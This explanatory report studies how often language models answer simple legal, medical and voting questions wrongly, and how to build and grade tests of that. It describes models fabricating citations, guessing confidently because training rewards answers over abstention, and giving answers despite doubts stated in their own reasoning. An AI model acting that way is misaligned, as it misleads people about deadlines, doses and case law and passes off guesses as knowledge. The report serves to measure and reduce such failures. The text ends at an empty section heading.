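# How Reliable Large Language Models Are on Simple Factual Questions about Law, Medicine and Voting

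## What counts as a simple question and what counts as a failure

A large language model, or model for short, is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can answer questions in ordinary language. Most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, or through the AI summary that Google places above its search results. Some of the questions they ask have a settled answer, such as when voter registration closes, whether a court case exists, or how much of a medicine is safe. Models get some of these wrong, and the measured error rate depends a good deal on what the researcher counts as a failure.

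### Three simple questions

One example of a simple question is what the last day was to register online to vote in Michigan for the general election of November 3, 2026. The answer is October 19. Another is who wrote the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 case behind the warning that American police read to suspects. The answer is Chief Justice Earl Warren. A third is how much acetaminophen (the painkiller in Tylenol, called paracetamol in Europe) a healthy adult may take in 24 hours, according to the US Food and Drug Administration. The answer is 4,000 milligrams, counting every product that contains it.

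Each answer fits on one line and has an authoritative source: the state's election office, the published opinion, or the regulator. The election office is a good source for voting questions because, as States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) points out, the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so a change appears there first.

A simple factual question has a short answer that an authoritative source settles for a given date and place. The Michigan question needs a year because state law sets the deadline fifteen days before the election, whose date changes. Two years earlier, the deadline fell on October 21. The question about Ernesto Miranda's case needs to name the court because the Arizona Supreme Court ruled on it before the U.S. Supreme Court did, and Justice Ernest McFarland wrote the Arizona opinion. The acetaminophen question needs to name an authority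 because the label on Extra Strength Tylenol gives a limit of 3,000 milligrams a day, and someone who asks only for "the maximum" could fairly get either number.

That definition excludes exam problems in law and medicine, which give the candidate all the relevant facts, often with a list of possible answers, and test the reasoning from there. A member of the public has no such list and may not know which facts matter. The definition also excludes legal argument. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026), written by a defense lawyer, describes clients who want to know whether a charge can be dismissed. They can't look up the answer, because it depends on what happened during the encounter with the police. If a chatbot offers a promising Tennessee ruling to someone facing a charge in Kansas, whether the ruling exists and who wrote it are simple questions,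 but whether it helps the client is a matter for argument. Diagnosis is excluded for a similar reason, since a reference book can settle a maximum dose but not what is causing a particular patient's headache.

A question can be simple even if a model has difficulty answering it. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) put ordinary voter questions about ten US states to six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. Two responses from Meta's model, Muse Spark, gave the date of Election Day as November 4, 2026, instead of November 3. Few facts about an election are easier to state or check. Because of how developers train it, a model may well write a fluent page on how *Miranda* changed police work and then get a date wrong.

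### Where an answer comes from

During training, developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the training text well. After that the numbers stay fixed. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends. After the words "The opinion in *Miranda v. Arizona* was written by Chief Justice Earl", the model assigns nearly all the probability to "Warren", because that pairing appears many times in the training text. People call this answering from memory, though the program doesn't look up a stored entry for *Miranda*.

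When a deadline appeared only once in the training text, or never, the model answers by the same procedure and in equally smooth prose. It can therefore produce a hallucination, which is a fluent statement, citation or quotation that the facts or the cited source do not support. The training text also lacks anything that changed after the developers collected it. Models usually pick each word with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once per model, state and language, so they warn readers to treat the gaps between models as only indicative.

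In retrieval, the system fetches documents, often by web search, and gives them to the model with the question before it answers. The model still predicts one word after another, but the text it is continuing may now contain the right date. The answer then depends heavily on the page retrieved. A notice left over from 2024 will supply the 2024 deadline, and a model can also misread a good page. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, the researchers enabled web search, and all six models still gave some outdated answers.

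Results also depend on whether the tester uses a chatbot or an API. A chatbot is a consumer product built on a model, with its own instructions, search tools and safeguards. An API is the interface that developers use to reach the model, and it may lack some or all of these. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through APIs, with search added, and acknowledge that a voter using the companies' own apps might have seen different responses. Testing the consumer product avoids that problem, but companies change their products without notice, so results can depend on the date of the test. States United was partway through testing Google's AI search when, around February 2, 2026, it began answering election questions with bare lists of links instead of written summaries, which had averaged 224.5 words.

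### Five outcomes

Grading starts with an answer key, a dated and sourced list of correct answers. De la Fuente and colleagues compiled theirs from official sources before they graded anything, and included the basic facts as well as the deadlines, exceptions and pending changes that a voter would need. A response graded against such a key can have one of five outcomes.

- A correct answer agrees with the key and leaves out nothing the asker needs in order to act safely.
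- An incomplete answer contains only true claims but omits something of that sort.
- An outdated answer was once correct, but a new rule, date or finding has overtaken it.
- A wrong answer contains a claim that the key contradicts.
- An abstention states that the model does not know, declines the question, or only refers the user to another source.

Suppose a Michigan resident asks on October 20, 2026, "Can I still register to vote in the November election?" According to the answer key, registration online and by mail closed the day before, but residents can register in person at their city or township clerk's office, with proof of residency, until 8 p.m. on Election Day. The responses below are invented.

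| Outcome | Sample response | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Yes, but only in person now. Take proof of residency to your city or township clerk's office by 8 p.m. on November 3." | It matches the key and tells the resident what to do. |
| Incomplete | "Registration online and by mail closed on October 19." | True, but it omits the one route still open. |
| Outdated | "Yes. You have until October 21 to register online or by mail." | This was the deadline in 2024. |
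| Wrong | "Yes. Michigan lets you register online right up to Election Day." | The key contradicts it, and it was not true in 2024 either. |
| Abstention | "I can't confirm current deadlines. Please check the Michigan Department of State's website." | It makes no claim about the deadline and points to the source. |

The incomplete response contains nothing false, but it is arguably the most dangerous of the five because a resident who reads it may conclude that it is too late and stay home. The outdated response is hard to catch because it is plausible and only two days off.

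Some responses could fit more than one class. An outdated answer contradicts the current answer key, so it is strictly also wrong, but graders class it separately because it has a different cause and a fresher source might have prevented it. A response that mixes true claims with a false one counts as wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues graded a response as inaccurate if it invented a requirement, deadline, document or contact, or if it presented a conditional outcome as automatic.

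"Incomplete" is the most subjective category, since almost any answer could include more. De la Fuente and colleagues judged completeness by whether a voter who followed the response could have a ballot rejected, miss a deadline or be turned away by poll workers. States United set a higher standard because it held that an accurate answer can still be inadequate. In its second round of tests, in January and February 2026, its graders found no factual errors, but ChatGPT left declared candidates off the list in 88.9 percent of its answers about races for governor and mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4 percent of its responses overall. It is debatable whether a missing web address should count against an otherwise complete answer, but a missing candidate is a clearer omission.

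Abstentions are hard to score because their value depends on the question. Nobody can answer "where is my closest polling location?" without an address, and States United considers the only responsible reply to be sending the voter to the official lookup tool. But refusing to give the date of Election Day is unhelpful. Ideally, a model would abstain exactly when it would otherwise guess wrong, which requires good calibration, meaning that the model's confidence closely matches how often it is right. Google's lists of links count as abstentions under the definition above, even if they contain useful pages.

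A false-premise question assumes something untrue. One example is "Why did Chief Justice Warren dissent in *Miranda*?" The only correct answer is that he did not dissent, and an answer that explains his reasons for dissenting is wrong.

The reported failure rate can change several-fold depending on what counts as a failure. Of the 900 English responses to ordinary voter questions that de la Fuente and colleagues collected, 6 percent were inaccurate. The figure rises to 12 percent if outdated responses are included, and to 29 percent, after rounding, if incomplete ones are included as well. In its plainest sense, "error rate" means wrong answers divided by all questions asked, which gives the 6 percent. Anyone who quotes the 29 percent should explain that more than half of the responses it counts were right at their core. Neither figure shows whether a voter would have done better elsewhere.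 That comparison requires a human baseline, which is the error rate, on the same questions, of the people or sources that users would otherwise consult.

### How many people ask

Health is the most common of the three subjects. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 22 to 28, 2026. Of all adults surveyed, 34 percent used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter used them to diagnose symptoms, and 15 percent to help decide whether to see a doctor. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, gives a similar share, 32 percent over the past year.

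*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower number from another Pew survey, with 20 percent of adults using chatbots for "medical advice" (Pew Research Center, 2026). The report was published in June, but the interviews date from February. The difference is probably due more to wording than to a surge in use between February and June, since someone who asks a chatbot to explain a lab result may not think of that as advice. In the same survey, 49 percent of adults used chatbots at all, 42 percent used them to search for information, and 60 percent read the AI summaries above search results, which also reach people who never set out to ask a model anything.

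The legal figures are less reliable. Davies cites a survey by Clio, which sells software to law firms, in which nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question and 46 percent said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, a British study by the legal charity JUSTICE, has firmer figures on a narrower group. JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3 percent) had used a chatbot for help with it. They made up about 7 percent of everyone surveyed. Only 6 percent of the chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone. The researchers recruited through Prolific, an online platform, so the sample may lean toward people at ease with software.

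Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8 percent of 5,273 US adults were using chatbots for information about the midterms in mid-October 2026. Most of them wanted to know about candidates. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report, adds that 40 percent of these chatbot users asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. That is about 3 percent of US adults, or very roughly eight million people.

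None of these surveys counted simple factual questions separately, though the voting figure comes closest. Of the 233 British chatbot users, 77 shared their conversations, which include direct questions about rights and procedure but also many requests to draft letters, translate legal jargon or give reassurance. Much of the health use is for diagnosis. The shares for law and health therefore measure how many people use chatbots for those subjects at all. The share who ask a question with one checkable answer must be smaller, but how much smaller is unknown.

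### Why law, medicine and voting together

In all three fields, people tend to ask because they are about to do something, such as take another tablet, answer a court notice or drive to a polling place. They would also have difficulty noticing a mistake. Davies gives the example of a reader who looks up a case the chatbot cited, finds it on a court's website and feels reassured, although only a closer reading would show whether the judge said what the chatbot claims. Users' satisfaction doesn't show that the answers were correct either. Among the health users in the June survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 47 percent found the information extremely or very helpful and only 5 percent found it unhelpful, but a person who received a plausible wrong dose would have had no reason to complain.

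People may also discover the mistake too late. Someone who misses the last chance to register cannot vote in that election, even if the developer later corrects the chatbot. A court can penalize a litigant for citing a case that does not exist. Acetaminophen is perhaps the worst example, because someone who has taken a dangerous amount can feel fairly well for the first day while the drug is already damaging their liver.

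## Why models get easy questions wrong

A chatbot can give the wrong voter registration deadline because the right one never appeared in its training text, because the model failed to reproduce a date that did appear, or because it copied the date from an old web page. The response reads much the same in each case, so a tester has to change the question or the conditions and ask again to find the cause.

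### Rare facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the best-known account of why models invent facts that their training text barely covers. Their argument compares two tasks, producing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. A language model assigns a probability to every statement it could produce, so anyone can turn it into a judge by choosing a cutoff and calling everything above it valid. Kalai and colleagues imagine giving this judge a mixture, half of it true statements from the training text and half plausible errors picked at random, with the cutoff at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that

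generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, and ordinary training on text pushes it toward zero. The term before it is small when a question has many possible wrong answers, such as the 364 wrong dates for a birthday. If the training text contains no clue to a person's birthday, the judge does little better than chance, so its error rate is near one half. Doubling that rate gives a generation error rate near one.

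To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's log are species that appear there only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be species new to the log. In the same way, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once indicates how often a question will concern a fact that the text lacks altogether. The model may well memorize the facts it met once. The guaranteed errors come from the absent facts, which the once-only facts help to count. For facts that follow no pattern, the bound is

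error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of once-only statements, E is the number of wrong answers available and N is the number of training statements. The bound holds with at least 99 percent probability.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 0.20. The term 2/364 subtracts about half a percentage point and the term with N about 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) will give a wrong birthday at least 18 percent of the time. This is close to Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb of 20 percent. With only one million statements and the same s, the lower bound on the error rate falls to less than 8 percent.

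The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact is random and independent of the others, that there is one way to write it, and that people ask about facts as often as the text mentions them. The first assumption favors the model, since real text contains errors that it can copy. The assumption that facts are random matters most for law, medicine and voting. A model can work out Michigan's registration deadline if it reproduces the rule and the election date, but no rule would let it work out a docket number or the address of a polling place. The bound also applies only to a base model, which has learned to predict text and has had no further training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

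The theory fits country capitals, which appear often in the training text and which models rarely get wrong. It fits references to books and articles less well, because these also tend to appear many times, on publishers' sites, CVs and reading lists, yet models still invent them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that ten models fabricated between 11.4 percent (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) of the references they produced. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) accept that facts that appear only once in the training text do not explain this. They suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database.

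More recent work suggests that models often store rare facts but fail to recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in several ways on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking (writing out intermediate steps before the answer) they could not recall 25 to 33 percent. Their encoding rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, but their recall rates often differed by more than 25 points.

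Their test of recall is strict. A model had to answer four questions about each fact, two in each direction, so it failed if it could say where Oasis played its first gig but could not name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Wikipedia is also a favored source of training text, unlike a county clerk's notices, so models may not have stored local facts at all. Still, *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In 16 to 47 percent of the hallucinations it examined in models trained to follow instructions, the model had given substantial probability to the correct answer, and the share rose with model size.

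A tester can recognize a missing fact by asking the same question several times and seeing whether the answers vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1. His birthday is in autumn. If a model can pick the right answer from a list, or finds it after thinking, it more likely learned the fact but failed to recall it. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time probably has a different problem, such as having learned an outdated rule.

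### Rewards for guessing

A model that lacks a fact could still abstain, and developers train models further after the prediction stage, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models discourages abstaining. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a birthday picked at random has a higher expected score than a blank. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025 gave no credit for abstaining.

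The effect on rankings is easy to see. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made many fewer errors. By accuracy alone, as Kalai and colleagues point out, o4-mini came out slightly ahead. They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models, which was to generate two answers and abstain if they disagreed. Wrong answers fell for every model, but so did accuracy, in Gemini 3 Pro's case from 71 to 61 percent. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy would have thrown the safeguard out. (A scoring rule that subtracts points for wrong answers reverses the choice.)

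Those results establish that the incentive exists. It is harder to say how much of models' behavior it explains, but *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an answer. It combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. Some rest on false premises, some leave out a necessary detail, and some concern events after training. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. One of the systems tested was Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Its abstention mostly improved in the earlier stages and then got worse in the last one, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct.

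Kirichenko and colleagues found the same in reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. They compared two such models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 percent on average, even on mathematics and science questions, where it raised accuracy. Letting the models think for longer generally made abstention worse or left it unchanged. The written reasoning often contained doubts, but the models gave a definite answer anyway. Results for OpenAI's o1, a closed model, were mixed, and results from two open models from early 2025 are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

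Later studies mostly support the finding but narrow it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions across six model families. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining relative to answering, although the difference came from four of the six pairs. All the reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people whose responses the researchers analyzed. The models usually identified the missing information in the first quarter of their written reasoning, which suggests that they fail after detecting the problem. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a small model, fabricated an answer more than 40% of the time even when its reasoning explicitly noted a missing premise. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports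 that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain when it isn't. On medical exam questions, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that reasoning made Qwen models only slightly less likely to abstain.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*, whose wiki records when each item was added. Its 300 unanswerable questions concern items that the wiki documented only after March 31, 2025, the last date covered by the pages the models could search. Without retrieval, thinking made 8 of 13 models less likely to acknowledge that they lacked the answer, by 14 percentage points on average, and made none more likely to do so. With retrieval, the effect varied by model. In many of the cases where thinking stopped a model from abstaining, the model denied that the item existed. Counting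 these denials as abstentions would change the finding about thinking, but this report counts them as wrong answers because denying that a real item exists contradicts the answer key.

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. But if a model has not encountered the answer before, thinking may only produce a better-argued guess.

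Newer models still guess when their reasoning is turned down. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models on passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case, with the description of what that case decided blanked out. The models had to pick the missing description from a list that always included a "none" option. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct description with one from another case, so "none" was the right answer. On these items, six text-generating models at their lowest reasoning settings chose a wrong description between 38 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86 percent (GPT-4o-mini) of the time. GPT-6 Luna did so 67 percent of the time. When the correct description was listed, all six wrongly chose "none" less than 8 percent of the time. Demir used only one prompt, and other wording might produce more caution.

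A tester can detect guessing by repeating the question with an instruction to abstain unless confident. If the model then abstains instead of giving the wrong answer, it had some usable signal of its own uncertainty but did not act on it under the original conditions. Another good sign of guessing is a doubt that appears in the model's visible reasoning but does not affect its answer.

### Rules that change over time or between places

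A model's training text doesn't include rules made after the text was collected, but it often includes the rules they replaced. The old rule may also appear on many more pages than the new one. A model trained on hundreds of mentions of Michigan's 2024 deadline can still reproduce it fluently in 2026. Better general knowledge doesn't necessarily help. Kirichenko and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to abstain less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

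The *Minecraft* questions show how models respond when there is no older answer to repeat. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides, and the correct answer is 4. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, answered 8. Qwen3 32B, with thinking on and older wiki pages supplied, replied that the item was not recognized and so provided 0 points, then gave the figure for golden horse armor. Without retrieval, the 27 models that Thakur and colleagues tested, some of them both with and without thinking, acknowledged a lack of knowledge on an average of only 17.1 percent of the unanswerable questions. A new statute likewise has no older answer for a model to repeat, and the person asking may know of the statute when the model does not.

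Models probably make a similar substitution when rules differ by state. Many states close voter registration about thirty days before an election, while others accept it on the day itself, and the pages that explain these rules use nearly the same words. If a question omits the state, or names one that the training text seldom discusses, the model is likely to give the rule most common in similar passages. Neither Thakur and colleagues nor Demir directly tested whether models confuse jurisdictions, but giving Ohio's deadline in place of Michigan's would be the same kind of error as giving golden armor in place of copper, or a similar case in place of the right one.

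These errors are recognizable because the wrong answer is correct for another year or place. A tester can identify them quickly by keeping the previous election's dates and the neighboring states' rules next to the answer key. A date that matches none of these is more likely to be made up.

### Searches that do not happen or find the wrong page

Retrieval helps a great deal with most of the problems above. In the *Minecraft* study, fetching five passages raised accuracy on answerable questions from 24.3 to 68.5 percent. On unanswerable questions, models acknowledged that information was missing 56.4 percent of the time, up from 17.1 percent. But a chatbot with a search tool does not necessarily use it for every question. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. One answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. Each chatbot invented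 a different expansion without searching the web.

Even when a model searches, it may not find the answer. The system that Thakur and colleagues built found the passage with the answer for 91 percent of the answerable questions. For the rest, the model received related text without the fact it needed. When models could request up to two further rounds of searching, accuracy rose only from 68.5 to 69.3 percent, and acknowledgment of gaps fell from 56.4 to 46.4 percent. In one example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a new *Minecraft* creature called the Sulfur Cube. After searching again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. A page about absentee ballots in the wrong county could mislead a model in the same way, though it is not yet known whether the *Minecraft* figures carry over to official websites, which are less tidy than a wiki.

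When a model that can search gets a question wrong, the tester should check the search record before the answer. If the log or citations list no page, the model answered from memory. If they list a page, the error may come from its being out of date or from the wrong jurisdiction. The tester can then paste the correct official page into the question. If the model now answers correctly, the search had failed to retrieve the right information. Otherwise, the model misread the page.

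### False premises

In most of the text a model learns from, a reason follows a "why" question. A model asked "Why did Chief Justice Warren dissent in *Miranda*?" is therefore likely to explain the dissent, even if it reliably names Warren as the author of the majority opinion. Training that rewards answering strengthens this tendency, because a grader can mistake a correction for a failure to answer.

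Kirichenko and colleagues found that questions with false premises were among the types that remained difficult for models. The models did well on questions nobody has an answer to, but much worse on those that required them to reject something the user had said. OpenAI's o1 beat the older GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions but not on the benchmark as a whole.

Asking the question neutrally shows whether a false premise caused the error. If the model correctly answers "Did Warren dissent in *Miranda*?" but still explains his dissent when asked why he dissented, it had the fact but was misled by the premise. If it gets both questions wrong, it lacks the fact.

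Models also make the opposite error of rejecting true premises, which a test made up entirely of false premises will miss. Qwen3 32B, for example, wrongly answered that copper horse armor does not exist. A model trained last year may likewise reject a true premise when a voter asks about a requirement that took effect last month. Training a model to challenge users more often may make it accept fewer false premises but reject more true ones, so tests also need questions with surprising but true premises.

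### Facts that drop out of longer answers

A model may correctly answer "Can I register in person in Michigan on Election Day?" but leave that option out when asked "How do I register to vote in Michigan?" The second question is broad, so the model gives a general account of registration. Such an account typically includes the online form and the mail deadline, but it may omit the exception that matters to someone registering late.

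Calderon and colleagues found that whether a model produces a fact depends heavily on how closely the question resembles the text in which the fact appeared. A broad question gives fewer cues than a direct one, so it is unsurprising that models omit facts from long answers, though the researchers asked only for short answers and did not measure such omissions. They suggest that facts a model can recall without thinking are best suited to use in longer responses.

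Standard theory and standard tests both tend to overlook cases where a model leaves out a fact it could produce. Kalai and colleagues count a long response as an error if it contains any falsehood, so an otherwise accurate response that omits a crucial exception counts as valid. States United found that ChatGPT left candidates out of its answers about governors' races, which could have happened for this reason or because the model lacked the information. Only a direct question can distinguish the two causes. If the model confirms the candidacy when asked "Is this person running?", the broad answer omitted a fact that the model could produce. The tester should ask the direct question in a fresh conversation because the earlier answer may influence the later one.

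### Why high exam scores do not rule this out

Models that pass professional exams make all of these mistakes, even though a question about a deadline seems easier than an exam. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in several families of models that are now old, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. The models usually did better on questions that people found easy, but users could not count on correct answers at any level of difficulty. Early models often avoided questions they could not answer, while larger models with more training on instructions and human feedback gave plausible wrong answers much more often.

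Later research has found some of the reasons why models can do well on exams and still get easy questions wrong. One is that many exams are multiple choice. Calderon and colleagues found that models had trouble producing the answer to a reversed question but were at no disadvantage in recognizing it among options. Exams also draw on material that textbooks repeat many times, so they include few of the facts that appear only once in the training data, which are the ones that Kalai and colleagues' bound concerns. And exam questions nearly always have an answer, so they don't test whether a model abstains when it should.

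Larger models know more, but they are little better at abstaining when they don't know the answer. Thakur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between size and accuracy among 20 open models. How often models acknowledged a gap in their knowledge was not significantly related to their size, or to their release date across all 27 models. Kirichenko and colleagues had similarly found almost no difference in abstention between versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

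Questions that are easy for people can also be hard for a language model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten tries it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

In Demir's results, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right description of a case 88.2 percent of the time when the list always included it, the best result among the text-generating models. But when the right description was missing, the model still picked a wrong one in 37.8 percent of items.

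## Building the test: questions, answer key, conditions and grading

In Demir's test, one change to the list of options determined whether the same model looked reliable or unreliable. Test designers make similar choices when they pick the questions, write the answer key, set the conditions and grade the responses. A bad choice usually affects the results in a way that readers can learn to recognize.

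### Finding the questions

Real users' questions are the best guide to what people ask, but the chatbot companies hold most of them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a benchmark that began with factual questions on topics many users had shown interest in. Its developers then discarded the questions that models answered easily and kept only those whose answers Wikipedia supports. Relying on Wikipedia makes sense for a test of memory, because models have very likely trained on it, but it would work poorly for a voting test because people don't generally use Wikipedia to find their county's polling places.

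Experts can write the questions instead. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente and colleagues consulted current and former election officials and wrote 15 neutral questions for each of ten states. Seven covered the same topics in every state, and eight concerned that state's unusual or recently changed rules. Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024), in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, took many of their questions from the FAQ pages of local election offices. Their work was part of the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study. An FAQ page shows what voters ask and supplies an official answer, but a model may have trained on that page, which would inflate its score. Questions written by experts tend to lower the score, because experts know which rules are tricky and tend to ask about them.

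A database yields far more items for the money, as Demir's 5,314 court passages show, but the items can be monotonous. SimpleQA has a similar problem, although OpenAI had trainers write its 4,326 questions, each with a link to a supporting web page (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 of the questions, or 2.8 percent, were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model weak on Colombian local history would therefore lose a noticeable part of its score on one topic.

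Haas and colleagues allowed only one question per source page, then used software to find questions with similar meaning or wording. This cut the set from 4,326 questions to 2,664. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed little, from 55.1 to 54.4 percent. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Repeated questions may therefore have little effect on an average score, but they make a test look larger than it is. They can also skew it toward one topic, as when 40 of 45 questions are about voter ID.

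### Wording them

SimpleQA's rules for question writers are a good starting point for any factual test. Each question must have a single indisputable answer, so it usually has to specify the kind of answer expected. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be correctly answered with "Chicago" or the name of a law firm, so the writer has to ask "which city" or "which company". Similarly, the writer has to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". The answer must also stay the same over time. Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to check the drafts for missing units, multiple answers and answers that would change, and sent the flagged questions back to their writers.

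They also banned phrases such as "as of 2023", which they thought contrived. *The FACTS Leaderboard* allows a date in the question, as in asking who was US president in 1995. Questions about law and voting need a date because almost every answer depends on it, and a voter might well type "for the November 2026 election".

Real people often ask several things at once, which breaks the single-answer rule. One of de la Fuente and colleagues' Michigan prompts asks whether the voter can vote early, how long early voting lasts and where to go. This is realistic, but it gives the model three chances to leave something out, which raises the count of incomplete answers. The wording can also affect whether a fact appears at all. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, put the same factual questions to 16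 models alone and as part of longer requests, and found systematic mismatches between the answers.

It is better to test a rule with both direct and broader questions and report the results separately. The voting study, for example, covered a Utah rule on mail ballots. The state asks mail voters for four digits from an ID, but in 2026 it will still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the question was specifically about the digits, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. Of 36 responses to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and five of those nine left out the signature check. A tester who asked only the direct question would have concluded that models are reliable on this rule.

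Leading questions also need separate treatment. Tiller and colleagues audited five chatbots on health topics for *BMJ Open*, using prompts written to push the models toward misinformation or bad advice. They acknowledged that this may have overstated how common bad answers are, according to the publisher's summary, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. They also mixed closed prompts, which often had one correct answer, with open prompts, which typically asked for a list. Open prompts produced 40 of the roughly 50 responses in the worst category, so a different mix would have changed the headline result.

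Leading questions may not always produce more errors. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* put eleven myths to several models under two framings, one in the voice of a convinced believer. Every model rejected the myths under both framings, but the replies to the believer were harder to read. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote five leading questions per state, graded them with different codes from the neutral questions and reported them separately. That seems the right approach, since a combined rate would mostly reflect how many leading questions the tester chose to include.

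### Places, languages and difficulty

De la Fuente and colleagues picked their ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in litigation, so they warn that their results describe higher-risk places and not the country as a whole. Choosing such places is an efficient way to find errors, but a tester who wants a national estimate should draw places at random, giving populous ones a greater chance of selection, and accept that many of the questions will be dull.

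Testing in a second language doubles the work and introduces new errors. In the published prompts for the same study, the English question about voting by mail in Michigan also asks whether the voter must request a ballot before every election, but the Spanish version leaves that part out. The last Ohio question names the state in English but not in Spanish. These errors probably explain little of the large gap that the study found between the languages, but they could account for differences in the answers to those particular questions. Someone fluent in both languages should compare each pair of questions before the test begins and use the election office's own terms. After grading, de la Fuente and colleagues made a similar comparison of the responses. They took the 25 questions with the widest gap between languages and reread all 300 answers side by side.

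Of the choices made in building a test, difficulty is the one that readers of published scores most often overlook. SimpleQA's writers could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models got it wrong. After cleaning the set, Haas and colleagues dropped 73 more questions that the leading models all answered correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4 to 55.6 percent even though the model had not changed. Filtering like this keeps a benchmark useful for ranking models, but the resulting error rate can't be used to estimate how often people get wrong answers. It can also bias scores against the models used for filtering. Wei and colleagues checked for that by testing Anthropic's Claude models and found that the questions were hard for them too.

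### Writing the answer key

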